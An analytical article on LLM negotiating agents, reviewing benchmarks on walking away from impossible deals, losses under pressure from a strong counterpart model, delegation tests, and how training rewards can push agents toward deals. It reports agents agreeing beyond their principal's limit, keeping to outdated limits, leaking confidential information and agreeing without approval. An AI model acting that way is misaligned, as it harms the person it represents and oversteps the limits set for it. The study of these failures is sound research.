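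Under these charges, an agent can save only a limited amount by leaving early. If a third of the negotiations were hopeless and an early exit saved four rounds in each, an agent would save about 67 dollars over a session. The balances of Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 differed by 306 dollars, so most of that gap must come from the terms of the deals they made or from deals they missed. The exact balances are uncertain because each model had only four sessions. A business with similar costs would still gain more from an agent that bargains well than from one that only leaves promptly.

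### Do agents leave because they recognise the problem?

The results don't show that agents with better estimates of the counterpart's reservation price left hopeless talks more often. They should have done so if they left because they recognised that no deal was possible. Zhang and colleagues report the average error in these estimates for ten of the models, and for nine of them it was between 10.6 and 12.6 points on the 100-point scale. Kimi K2.6 was off by 12.0 points and Claude Opus 4.7 by 11.8, yet Kimi left hopeless talks almost seven times as often. GPT-4o-mini had by far the worst estimates, with an average error of 21.5 points, but it left all of the hopeless talks.

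These averages cover feasible episodes too, so they don't measure exactly how well each model judged the infeasible ones. But they make it unlikely that differences in estimating skill explain the differences in exit. They also suggest that narrow gaps are hard for all the models, because an agent whose estimate is typically off by 12 points will often be wrong about whether a deal exists when the infeasibility gap is 10.

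How often an agent leaves a hopeless negotiation seems to depend more on its model than on the type of counterpart. A model's exit rate typically varied across counterpart types by about an eighth as much as exit rates varied between models. An agent that left about half of its hopeless talks with a friendly counterpart left at about the same rate when the counterpart was hostile.

Apart from GPT-4o-mini, the agents that left were nearly always right to do so. Kimi K2.6 left 304 no-deal episodes and, by subtraction from its total, about 20 feasible ones. Grok 4.20 left 266 no-deal episodes and only nine or ten feasible ones. Part of this pattern would appear even if the agents could not recognise when no deal was possible. Feasible talks tend to close early, so an agent that simply gave up on any talks still open in round eight would also leave mostly no-deal episodes. A better test would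 compare feasible and no-deal episodes still open in the same round, and check whether the agent was more likely to leave the no-deal ones.

An agent can score perfectly on exit without recognising whether a deal is possible, as GPT-4o-mini did. All 1,800 of its episodes ended in a deal or with its own departure. In one episode where a deal was possible, it was selling with a minimum of 30.9 to a buyer who would have paid up to 51.6. It opened at 90, received one counter-offer and left, explaining, "I cannot accept a price below my minimum threshold." It would have left in the same way if no deal had been possible.

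### Two ways to miss a deal

GPT-4o-mini missed 574 of the 1,200 possible deals, and it ended all 574 of those negotiations itself. Better information would not have solved the problem. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues told models the counterpart's exact reservation price, urgency and stance. The results imply that GPT-4o-mini closed only about 58 per cent of feasible deals with this information, compared with about 55 per cent without it. GPT-5, given the same information, closed almost all of them and captured 97 per cent of the surplus.

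GLM-5.1 missed deals for the opposite reason, by holding out too long. It closed every feasible deal as a buyer, but missed 59 of 600 as a seller. In all but one or two of these, the simulated buyer walked away, which it does only if the seller is still asking more than it can pay. GLM-5.1 had opened high and come down too slowly. Its persistence was profitable overall, since it captured a larger share of the surplus in the deals it closed than any other model did. An instruction to be more patient would therefore help GPT-4o-mini, which leaves too soon, but make GLM-5.1 worse.

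Being quick to refuse doesn't protect an agent from bad deals either. In another extension of the benchmark, the agent buys goods to resell at a profit. GPT-4o-mini reached no deal in 66 per cent of 192 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and the hand-written rules reached no deal in 33 to 35 per cent, probably close to the share where no deal was possible. If so, GPT-4o-mini missed about half of the possible deals here too. Yet 32.6 per cent of the deals it made lost money, while none of Claude Opus 4.6's did. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 68,592 dollars in total, and GPT-4o-mini earned 19,786.

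Zhang and colleagues describe these loss-making deals as breaches of the reservation price, but some of them may not be. Two of the hand-written rules also lost money on about 2 per cent of their deals, even though they can't go past their limits. The formula for the reservation price in this extension leaves out a fixed overhead, so a deal just inside the limit can still lose money. An agent that makes such a deal has obeyed its instructions, and whoever set the limit is at fault.

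### When the counterpart is another language model

Unlike a program with fixed rules, another language model can invent new ways to pressure an agent. It can also make mistakes of its own. Bergemann and colleagues tested negotiations between language models at Yale, using five models from 2025. Each model played both buyer and seller against all five, including itself. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated the sale of 200 items for which no deal was possible and 400 for which one was, for a total of 15,000 negotiations.

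When no deal was possible, buyers hardly ever overpaid, and no model did so in more than 0.4 per cent of negotiations. Sellers were less reliable. OpenAI's o3 never sold at a loss, but DeepSeek-V3 did so in 0.6 per cent of its no-deal negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 0.7 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9 per cent and GPT-4.1 in 2.3 per cent. The agents' instructions explicitly prohibited such deals and required them to calculate the value of an offer before responding.

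GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in no-deal negotiations only when the buyer was o3. Each model played 200 such negotiations against o3. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5 per cent of them and Flash in 9.5 per cent, which correspond to 23 and 19 losses. Their overall rates, 2.3 and 1.9 per cent of 1,000 no-deal negotiations with all five buyers, give the same totals.

A company that had tested GPT-4.1 only against those four buyers would have concluded that it was completely safe. The same doubt applies to the clean records in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, since a scripted counterpart may not press as effectively as a strong model. The 2026 models may well resist o3 better than GPT-4.1 did, but a test against a fixed program can't show that.

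Bergemann and colleagues link the losses to o3's aggressive bargaining. As a buyer, o3 conceded more slowly than any other model, giving up about 47 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit each round, while Flash gave up 67 per cent. But the tournament compared whole models, so it can't show whether slow concessions, persuasive messages or something else made the sellers give in. Aggressive bargaining alone can't be enough, because o3 as a seller never took a loss in 200 negotiations against o3 as a buyer.

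The same tournament suggests that conceding quickly doesn't prevent missed deals. As a buyer, o3 closed 98.0 per cent of possible deals, while Flash closed only 86.4 per cent despite conceding fastest. Flash also had the shortest negotiations, averaging 5.7 rounds out of ten. It did worst on cheaper items, where the ZOPA tends to be narrow, and closed 90 per cent of possible deals on the items its buyers valued most. Some missed deals are unavoidable when limits are private, but o3 missed far fewer with the same items and sellers.

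Pairs of language models can also fail to stop, as some did in the 2025 experiment with cars, electronics and property, where they got stuck in long loops. Zhang and colleagues almost never saw this, but their simulated counterpart was programmed to leave. If two agents both behaved as Claude Opus 4.7 did in that benchmark, each would usually wait for the other to end the talks, and a time limit would have to end them instead.

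### Does a real product make an impossible deal easier to spot?

Zhang and colleagues ran a second version of their benchmark with products and price histories from Amazon. None of the 11 models they tested made a false agreement, but this doesn't support their conclusion that real product information makes it easier for agents to recognise that no deal is possible. They compare the rate of false agreement in the Amazon version with a different measure from the original, the rate of agent-initiated exit, which ranged from 6 to 100 per cent. Ten of the same 11 models had already made no false agreements in the original version, and Qwen3.6-Plus had made just one, so the difference could easily be luck.

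A fair comparison would use exit rates from both versions and check whether agents breached their limits less often when they knew what the product was. Even that would be hard to interpret because of how the Amazon version sets its limits. When a deal is possible, the buyer's limit is at or above the product's reference price and the seller's is at or below it. When no deal is possible, the buyer's limit is always below the reference price and the seller's is always above it.

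The agents can see the product's average price, which is a reference of this kind. If it is 100 dollars, a buyer with a limit of 95 is certain to be in a no-deal episode, and a buyer with a limit of 105 in a feasible one, before either side makes an offer. The instructions don't mention this pattern, but an agent that assumed sellers want at least the average price would classify every case correctly.

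In real markets, a buyer who can pay 95 dollars for a bicycle that usually costs 100 may well find a seller who needs the money, so a buyer who leaves at once could miss a deal. Market prices are still useful evidence, and a sensible agent would combine them with the offers it receives. To test whether agents can do this, a benchmark would need some buyers with low limits who could still reach a deal and some with high limits who couldn't.

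The Yale tournament gives buyers a weaker version of the same hint. Its sellers' limits always lie between 60 and 90 per cent of the item's lowest past price. When no deal is possible, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so a buyer who looks up past prices can see that its budget is unusually small. Sellers can infer less from their own limits. A seller at the top of the range is about two and a half times as likely to be in a negotiation where no deal is possible as one at the bottom, but a deal can exist anywhere in the range. Buyers might therefore have found hopeless negotiations easier to recognise than sellers did, though this doesn't explain why a seller would accept a price below its own limit.

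### Agents that act for someone else

Negotiating agents will often face counterparts who claim that no better deal is available. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested how agents respond to such claims. The study covers 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, many of them much smaller than the models in the other tests. Each agent acted for a simulated person in a private sale or in a dispute over a refund, bill or deposit. The counterpart again followed fixed rules.

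An agent succeeded only if it reached the right outcome while respecting the limit of the person it represented, getting approval where required and keeping confidential information to itself. In 10 per cent of the scenarios, no acceptable agreement existed and the right outcome was to end without one. The success rates cover all the scenarios, so they mostly reflect cases in which a deal was possible.

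The models succeeded in 38 per cent of scenarios on average when the counterpart was cooperative. The average fell to 30 per cent when the counterpart opened with an extreme offer and conceded slowly, which Liu calls lowballing, and to 29 per cent when the counterpart stonewalled, for example by falsely claiming that an offer was final.

The two tactics seem to have caused different kinds of failure. Lowballing reduced success by about 7 percentage points and increased breaches of duty by 6, so most of the additional failures involved a breach. Stonewalling reduced success by 9 points but increased breaches by only 3. The other 6 points must be missed deals, because an agreement on unacceptable terms would have counted as a breach. Stonewalling makes a possible deal look impossible, and many agents appear to have been misled by it.

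Success rates fell most for some of the better models when the counterpart stonewalled. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the best model overall, succeeded in 82 per cent of scenarios with a cooperative counterpart and 56 per cent with a stonewalling one. Qwen3.5-27B fell from 59 per cent to 23 per cent. When the counterpart was an institution such as an insurer or a hospital, the agent could always ask for a supervisor, even if the counterpart said there was nobody to ask. Agents tried this in only 56 per cent of these cases. A front-line representative's refusal is weak evidence that no deal exists if somebody else has the authority to offer more.

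Fourteen of the 17 models agreed to terms beyond the person's limit in 5 per cent of episodes or fewer, though the smallest, Qwen3.5-0.8B, did so in 26 per cent. The models were worse at keeping up with changes to the limit. In about a third of the situations, the person tightened it partway through, like the company in the earlier example that halved its server hardware budget. Of the agreements that agents reached after such a change, 13 per cent satisfied only the old limit. These agents had been truthful about their earlier limit but had not checked whether it still applied.

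Liu also tested a simple program that never concedes. It succeeded in 13 per cent of scenarios, mostly because it reached no agreement in cases where none was acceptable. Four of the language models bargained more actively but succeeded in only 6 to 8 per cent of scenarios, because they often disclosed confidential information or agreed without permission.

Evidence from real transactions would be more persuasive than these simulations. Liu cites two field pilots by Anthropic, Project Deal and Project Swap, in which agents traded for employees. The choice of model affected the prices people got, and in Project Deal users didn't notice the difference. These findings don't show whether agents stopped when they should have. But a person who can't tell that an agent got a poor price is also unlikely to notice that it abandoned a good deal, unless someone checks what the other side would have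 accepted.

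## Does training push agents to close deals, and can it teach them to stop?

Training can push agents towards deals or away from them, depending on what it rewards. A common suspicion is that language models favour deals because developers train them to be agreeable. Bergemann and colleagues say that pre-training rewards fluency and agreeableness, whereas bargaining requires firmness, but they don't test this claim. Pre-training mainly teaches a model to predict text, so a tendency to agree is more likely to come from the later stage, in which developers adjust the model towards answers that people rate highly. Many people dislike ending talks without a deal, and their ratings could pass that dislike on to the model.

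A direct test would run one model, before and after that later stage, through negotiations where no deal is possible, and compare how often each version breached its limit and how often it left. The benchmarks described so far compare finished models from different companies, which differ in many other ways. Their results don't fit a simple version of the hypothesis. Recent chatbots almost never agree to impossible deals, and GPT-4o-mini, also built to be helpful, walked away from nearly half of the possible ones.

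In a related pilot study at Yale, Bergemann and colleagues trained two small models to bargain and measured how each stage of training changed their behaviour.

### Imitation, then trial and error

The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, or learning by imitation. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, played both buyer and seller in simulated sales. The researchers filtered the transcripts, split each one into its five to ten turns, and trained the Qwen3 models to produce R1's next turn from the conversation so far.

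The second stage was reinforcement learning, which makes a model's behaviour more or less likely depending on how it scores. Qwen negotiated against GPT-4.1, playing buyer or seller at random. It attempted each negotiation eight times, with the same item and limits. The training algorithm then made the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It also penalised Qwen for drifting far from its imitation-trained version.

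The score for each attempt was

*R* = 0.5 × parsing + 0.5 × execution + 0.5 × consistency + utility.

Each term runs from 0 to 1. Parsing is the share of the agent's messages that contain a properly formed command, and execution is the share of those commands that run successfully. Consistency falls if the agent accepts a worse offer than one it has already refused, or proposes worse terms than the counterpart has already refused. The consistency term doesn't involve the agent's reservation price. Utility is the agent's share of the surplus if it makes a profitable deal, and 0 otherwise.

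For an agent that makes no mistakes of form or consistency, the possible results include these:

| Result | Utility term | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves without a deal | 0 | 1.5 |
| Makes a deal at a loss | 0 | 1.5 |
| Makes a deal with 30 per cent of the surplus | 0.3 | 1.8 |

A sensible exit and a loss-making deal therefore score the same. The algorithm turns scores into a learning signal by comparing the eight attempts with each other:

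signal = (score − group average) / (group standard deviation + 0.0001).

In a no-deal episode, the utility term is 0 whatever the agent does. If all eight attempts score 1.5, the training signal for each is zero and the model learns nothing from them, even if some ended in a quick exit and others in a sale at a loss.

When a deal is possible, the attempts usually do differ. If six of them close with 30 per cent of the surplus and two leave, the signal is +0.58 for each deal and −1.73 for each exit. The figures would be almost the same if the deals captured only 3 per cent, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The model thus learns about leaving mainly from cases in which leaving was a mistake. These cases discourage breaches a little, since a loss-making deal scores less than a profitable one.

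The set-up also created a slight, accidental pressure to finish. Any attempt whose text exceeded 13,312 tokens (the word fragments that models process) scored zero. The opening instructions took about 2,500 tokens and each round about 1,100, so a negotiation that lasted all ten rounds would typically just exceed the limit. If one of eight attempts exceeded it and the rest scored 1.5, each of the other seven would get a signal of +0.38, whether it ended in a prompt exit or a loss-making sale.

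### What the models learned

The researchers tested each version against both GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, an OpenAI model that Qwen was not trained against, in the same 400 feasible and 400 no-deal episodes. Sellers committed almost all the breaches in no-deal episodes.

| Seller | Breaches in no-deal episodes, against GPT-4.1 | Breaches in no-deal episodes, against o3-mini | Possible deals closed with GPT-4.1 | Share of surplus in those deals |
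|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, before training | 4.0% | 4.0% | 80.0% | 32.5% |
| 8B, after imitation | 0.5% | 0.25% | 70.3% | 60.6% |
| 8B, after reinforcement | 4.0% | 6.5% | 78.3% | 31.7% |
| 14B, before training | 0% | 0.25% | 97.3% | 39.4% |
| 14B, after imitation | 0.25% | 0.25% | 49.3% | 58.0% |
| 14B, after reinforcement | 0.25% | 0% | 99.0% | 40.2% |

Against o3-mini, the 8B seller's breaches fell from 16 to 1 after imitation, then rose to 26 after reinforcement learning. The rise from 1 to 26 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the original 16 and the final 26 could be.

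The 14B seller hardly ever breached its limit at any stage. As a buyer, the 14B model breached its limit in two of 400 episodes (0.5 per cent) after reinforcement learning. A larger model may resist bad deals better, but the researchers also trained the two models differently. During reinforcement learning, they adjusted all of the 8B model's parameters and less than 1 per cent as many in the 14B model.

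Imitation made the 14B seller much more selective. Before training, it had made no false agreements against GPT-4.1, so there were none to prevent, but after training it missed half of the possible deals. It kept a larger share of the surplus in the deals it closed, but its overall take, counting missed deals as zero, fell from about 38 to 29 per cent of the available surplus. Imitation helped the 8B seller, which made fewer breaches and increased its overall take from 26 to 43 per cent.

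These results don't show that either model learned to recognise an impossible deal. A seller that holds out for better terms in every negotiation will miss more possible deals, as both sellers did after imitation, and may make fewer false agreements, as the 8B seller did. The no-deal results also count breaches, not exits, so they don't show whether either model left sooner.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that imitation taught the models to hold out for good terms and that reinforcement learning taught them to close deals. They trace the second effect to the reward, which gives nothing for a correct exit. That explains why reinforcement learning failed to protect the 8B seller's good record in no-deal episodes. It doesn't explain why, against GPT-4.1, reinforcement learning lowered the overall take for three of the four agents, since the reward's utility term does reward the overall take.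 The take fell from 43 to 25 per cent for the 8B seller, from 35 to 14 for the 8B buyer and from 32 to 21 for the 14B buyer. It rose only for the 14B seller, from 29 to 40 per cent.

Something else must have gone wrong in training. The final models behaved much like the untrained ones on most measures, as though reinforcement learning had mostly undone the imitation stage. The paper also reports that the share of episodes in which models breached their limits fell from above 30 per cent to below 5 per cent early in reinforcement learning, but the imitation-trained models that entered this stage had breached theirs in at most about 1 per cent of test episodes. More random choices during training could explain some of this difference. The study used two models, one training opponent and one algorithm. It is good evidence that a carelessly designed reward can fail to preserve caution, but weak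 evidence about how strongly such a reward pushes agents towards bad deals.

### What a penalty would teach

Bergemann and colleagues suggest, as future work, adding an explicit penalty for deals beyond the agent's limit. Under the formula, a penalty of 1 would lower the score for a loss-making deal from 1.5 to 0.5. If one of eight attempts at a no-deal episode ends in such a deal and the other seven score 1.5, the average is 1.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The signal is then −2.65 for that deal and +0.38 for each of the other attempts. Without the penalty, all eight signals would be zero.

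A penalty of 0.1 would give almost the same figures, again because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation. The size of the penalty matters more in feasible episodes, where the attempts also differ in how much surplus they capture.

The penalty works only when at least one attempt in a group breaches the limit. If each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of doing so, about 28 per cent of groups will contain a breach. If the chance is 0.25 per cent, only 2 per cent of groups will. The penalty therefore applies less often as the agent improves, which makes it hard to eliminate the last few breaches this way.

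This training also doesn't teach the agent when to leave. The seven attempts that avoided a breach all receive +0.38, whether the agent left in round three, left in round nine or waited for the counterpart to leave. An agent trained this way could learn to keep to its limit every time and still never end a hopeless negotiation.

### Rewarding an early exit

Deducting a small amount for each round would reward leaving early. Suppose the deduction is 0.01 per round, and in a no-deal episode the agent leaves in round three in four attempts and in round nine in four others. The early exits score 1.47 and get a signal of about +1, while the late ones score 1.41 and get about −1.

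The same algorithm could then make the agent leave too soon. Suppose that in an episode where a deal is possible, the agent leaves in round three in four attempts, scoring 1.47, and closes in round seven with 30 per cent of the surplus in four others, scoring 1.73. The signals are again about −1 and +1, this time in favour of staying. Leaving early saved 0.06 in the hopeless case and lost 0.26 in this one, but the training signals are equally strong in both. In round three the agent can't be sure which case it faces. Given the actual gains and losses, it should leave only if the chance that no deal exists is above about 81 per cent. Trained on equal signals, it would learn to leave at about 50 per cent.

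Subtracting the group's average reward without dividing by the standard deviation would keep training updates proportional to differences in reward. A designer who wants an agent to weigh the cost of a round against the value of a deal needs a method that preserves both amounts.

Zhang and colleagues charge agents for each round in the cash-balance version of their benchmark. They tested existing models without training them further, and they report balances and bankruptcies, so the results don't show whether the charge made any agent leave sooner.

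Bergemann and colleagues make two other proposals they have not tried. One is to teach agents to respect their limits first and to pursue surplus afterwards. But in their own experiment, the 8B seller began reinforcement learning with very few breaches in no-deal episodes and ended with many, which suggests the penalty would have to stay in place during the later stage.

The other proposal is to train against a variety of opponents. The best argument for it comes from their tournament of untrained models, in which three of the five sellers took losses in no-deal negotiations only when the buyer was o3. An agent that never meets such a buyer in training has little chance to learn to resist one. However, some of what Qwen learned by imitation carried over to an unfamiliar opponent, as the 8B buyer's share of the surplus in deals with o3-mini rose from 11 to 36 per cent. Training an agent to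 stop should include opponents that never leave, because otherwise the agent can do well by waiting for the other side to leave.

### Enforcing the limit in code

A few lines of ordinary software can keep an agent to its limit without training, by comparing each price with the reservation price and blocking any offer or acceptance that breaches it. In both benchmarks, agents submit prices as structured commands separate from their messages, so this check would be easy to add. It would have stopped every breach the researchers counted. The hand-written rules in Zhang and colleagues' main test have this protection built in, and none of them breached a limit in its 1,800 episodes.

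The check would enforce an outdated budget or a wrongly calculated limit as strictly as a correct one. It would also miss a promise that an agent made in conversation, such as "I'm sure we could do 97", which would matter unless the software treated only structured offers as binding.

The check would not end the talks either, just as the hand-written rules do not. A language model subject to the same check could keep trying to exceed its limit, or it could repeat its final price and so reveal the limit. Code could also force an exit after a fixed number of rounds, but feasible negotiations in the Yale tournament lasted about six or seven rounds on average, so a cut-off at round five would have ended many that were about to succeed.

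### Asking for an estimate

Making the agent estimate the counterpart's limit before each move might help it notice when no deal is possible. Zhang and colleagues require such an estimate in every round, yet most of their agents seldom ended hopeless talks, so the requirement isn't enough by itself. It may still have helped somewhat, but the benchmark has no version without it for comparison.

The estimates were also too inaccurate for an agent to walk away with confidence. The overall error in the leading models' beliefs about the counterpart stayed level or grew over the ten rounds. Their estimates of the reservation price were typically off by about 12 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 if the errors follow a bell curve. A buyer with a limit of 100 who estimated the seller's at 108.7 would then have to put the chance that a deal was possible at 28 per cent, compared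 with 1.5 per cent in the earlier example.

The benchmark has agents report probabilities for the counterpart's stance but only a single figure for its reservation price. A figure such as 108.7 doesn't show how sure the agent is, and the stopping rule needs a probability. It would be better to ask agents for the probability that a deal is possible. Separate software could then weigh that probability against the burden of another round.

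Better information may not change what a model does. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave models the exact probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the counterpart's hidden characteristics. This closed 18 per cent of the gap between Grok 4.20's results and the best possible play, but only 1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, and it made GPT-4o-mini's results slightly worse. These figures measure profit, not decisions to walk away, but they are a reason to let software act on the estimate instead of leaving that step to the model.

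### Rewriting the instructions

Changing an agent's instructions takes fewer resources than training it. Zhang and colleagues tested how much this could achieve using GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. GPT-5 negotiated, Claude Opus 4.6 studied the results and rewrote the strategy advice, and the process repeated. When a deal was possible, the agent's score was the share of the surplus it captured. When no deal was possible, it scored 1 for walking away and 0 otherwise. Any breach lowered the score by half a point.

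Over 1,800 test episodes, the average score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38 per cent of the gap to the best possible play. Breaches and other serious violations also rose, from 0.33 to 0.94 per cent of episodes, or from about 6 to 17. Zhang and colleagues treat this as noise, though a rise of that size would be fairly unlikely by chance.

The new prompt also lowered GPT-5's agreement rate by about 7 percentage points, from about 66 per cent of all episodes. A deal was possible in two-thirds of episodes, so unless the original prompt had produced many false agreements, the agent was now missing roughly one possible deal in ten. Its overall result still improved because it got better prices in the others. The reported averages combine episodes where a deal was possible with those where none was, so they don't show whether the agent also became better at leaving talks when no deal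 was possible.

The final prompt suggests that the agent did not learn to leave negotiations early when no deal is possible. The prompt correctly states that there is probably no ZOPA if the counterpart's offers stay far from the agent's limit and barely move, but it tells the agent to "continue negotiating normally" and to reject the final offer if it is unacceptable. That advice is sensible when the score has no penalty for extra rounds. If each round had lowered the score, the optimiser might well have produced different advice.

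### Feedback that counts only purchases

Some methods reward more than profit, which can strengthen the pull towards a deal. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scores a buyer on how far the price is below the buyer's limit, how far it is below the seller's opening price, and how closely the purchase matches what the buyer wanted. To weight these three measures, the researchers asked 180 people to compare pairs of negotiations. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the combined measure scored 0.80 for predicting these people's preferences, and profit alone scored 0.68.

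All three parts of the formula depend on a purchase, so a buyer that leaves has nothing to score. Suppose a bicycle buyer has a limit of 115 dollars, and the seller has a cost of 105 and opens at 140. If the buyer pays 120, it exceeds its limit by 5. The formula deducts about 0.51 for overpaying but adds 0.50 for the discount and 1.10 for getting the right bicycle. The total is about 1.10, so exceeding the limit looks better than leaving.

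When no deal is possible, the formula can give a losing purchase a perfect score. It divides the buyer's gain, which is the buyer's limit minus the price, by the buyer's limit minus the seller's cost. If the limit is 95 and the cost is 105, a buyer who pays 105 has paid 10 more than its limit, but its score is −10 divided by −10, or 1, the same as for a perfect bargain. A designer would have to handle such cases separately.

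Oh and colleagues report that feedback based on this score raised deal rates for several models, both in the prompt and in fine-tuning. That is an improvement if the extra deals were good for both sides, but it doesn't show that the models know when to stop. To teach that, the feedback would have to score leaving higher than any purchase above the buyer's limit, and the people who set the score's weights would have to judge some negotiations that rightly ended without a sale.
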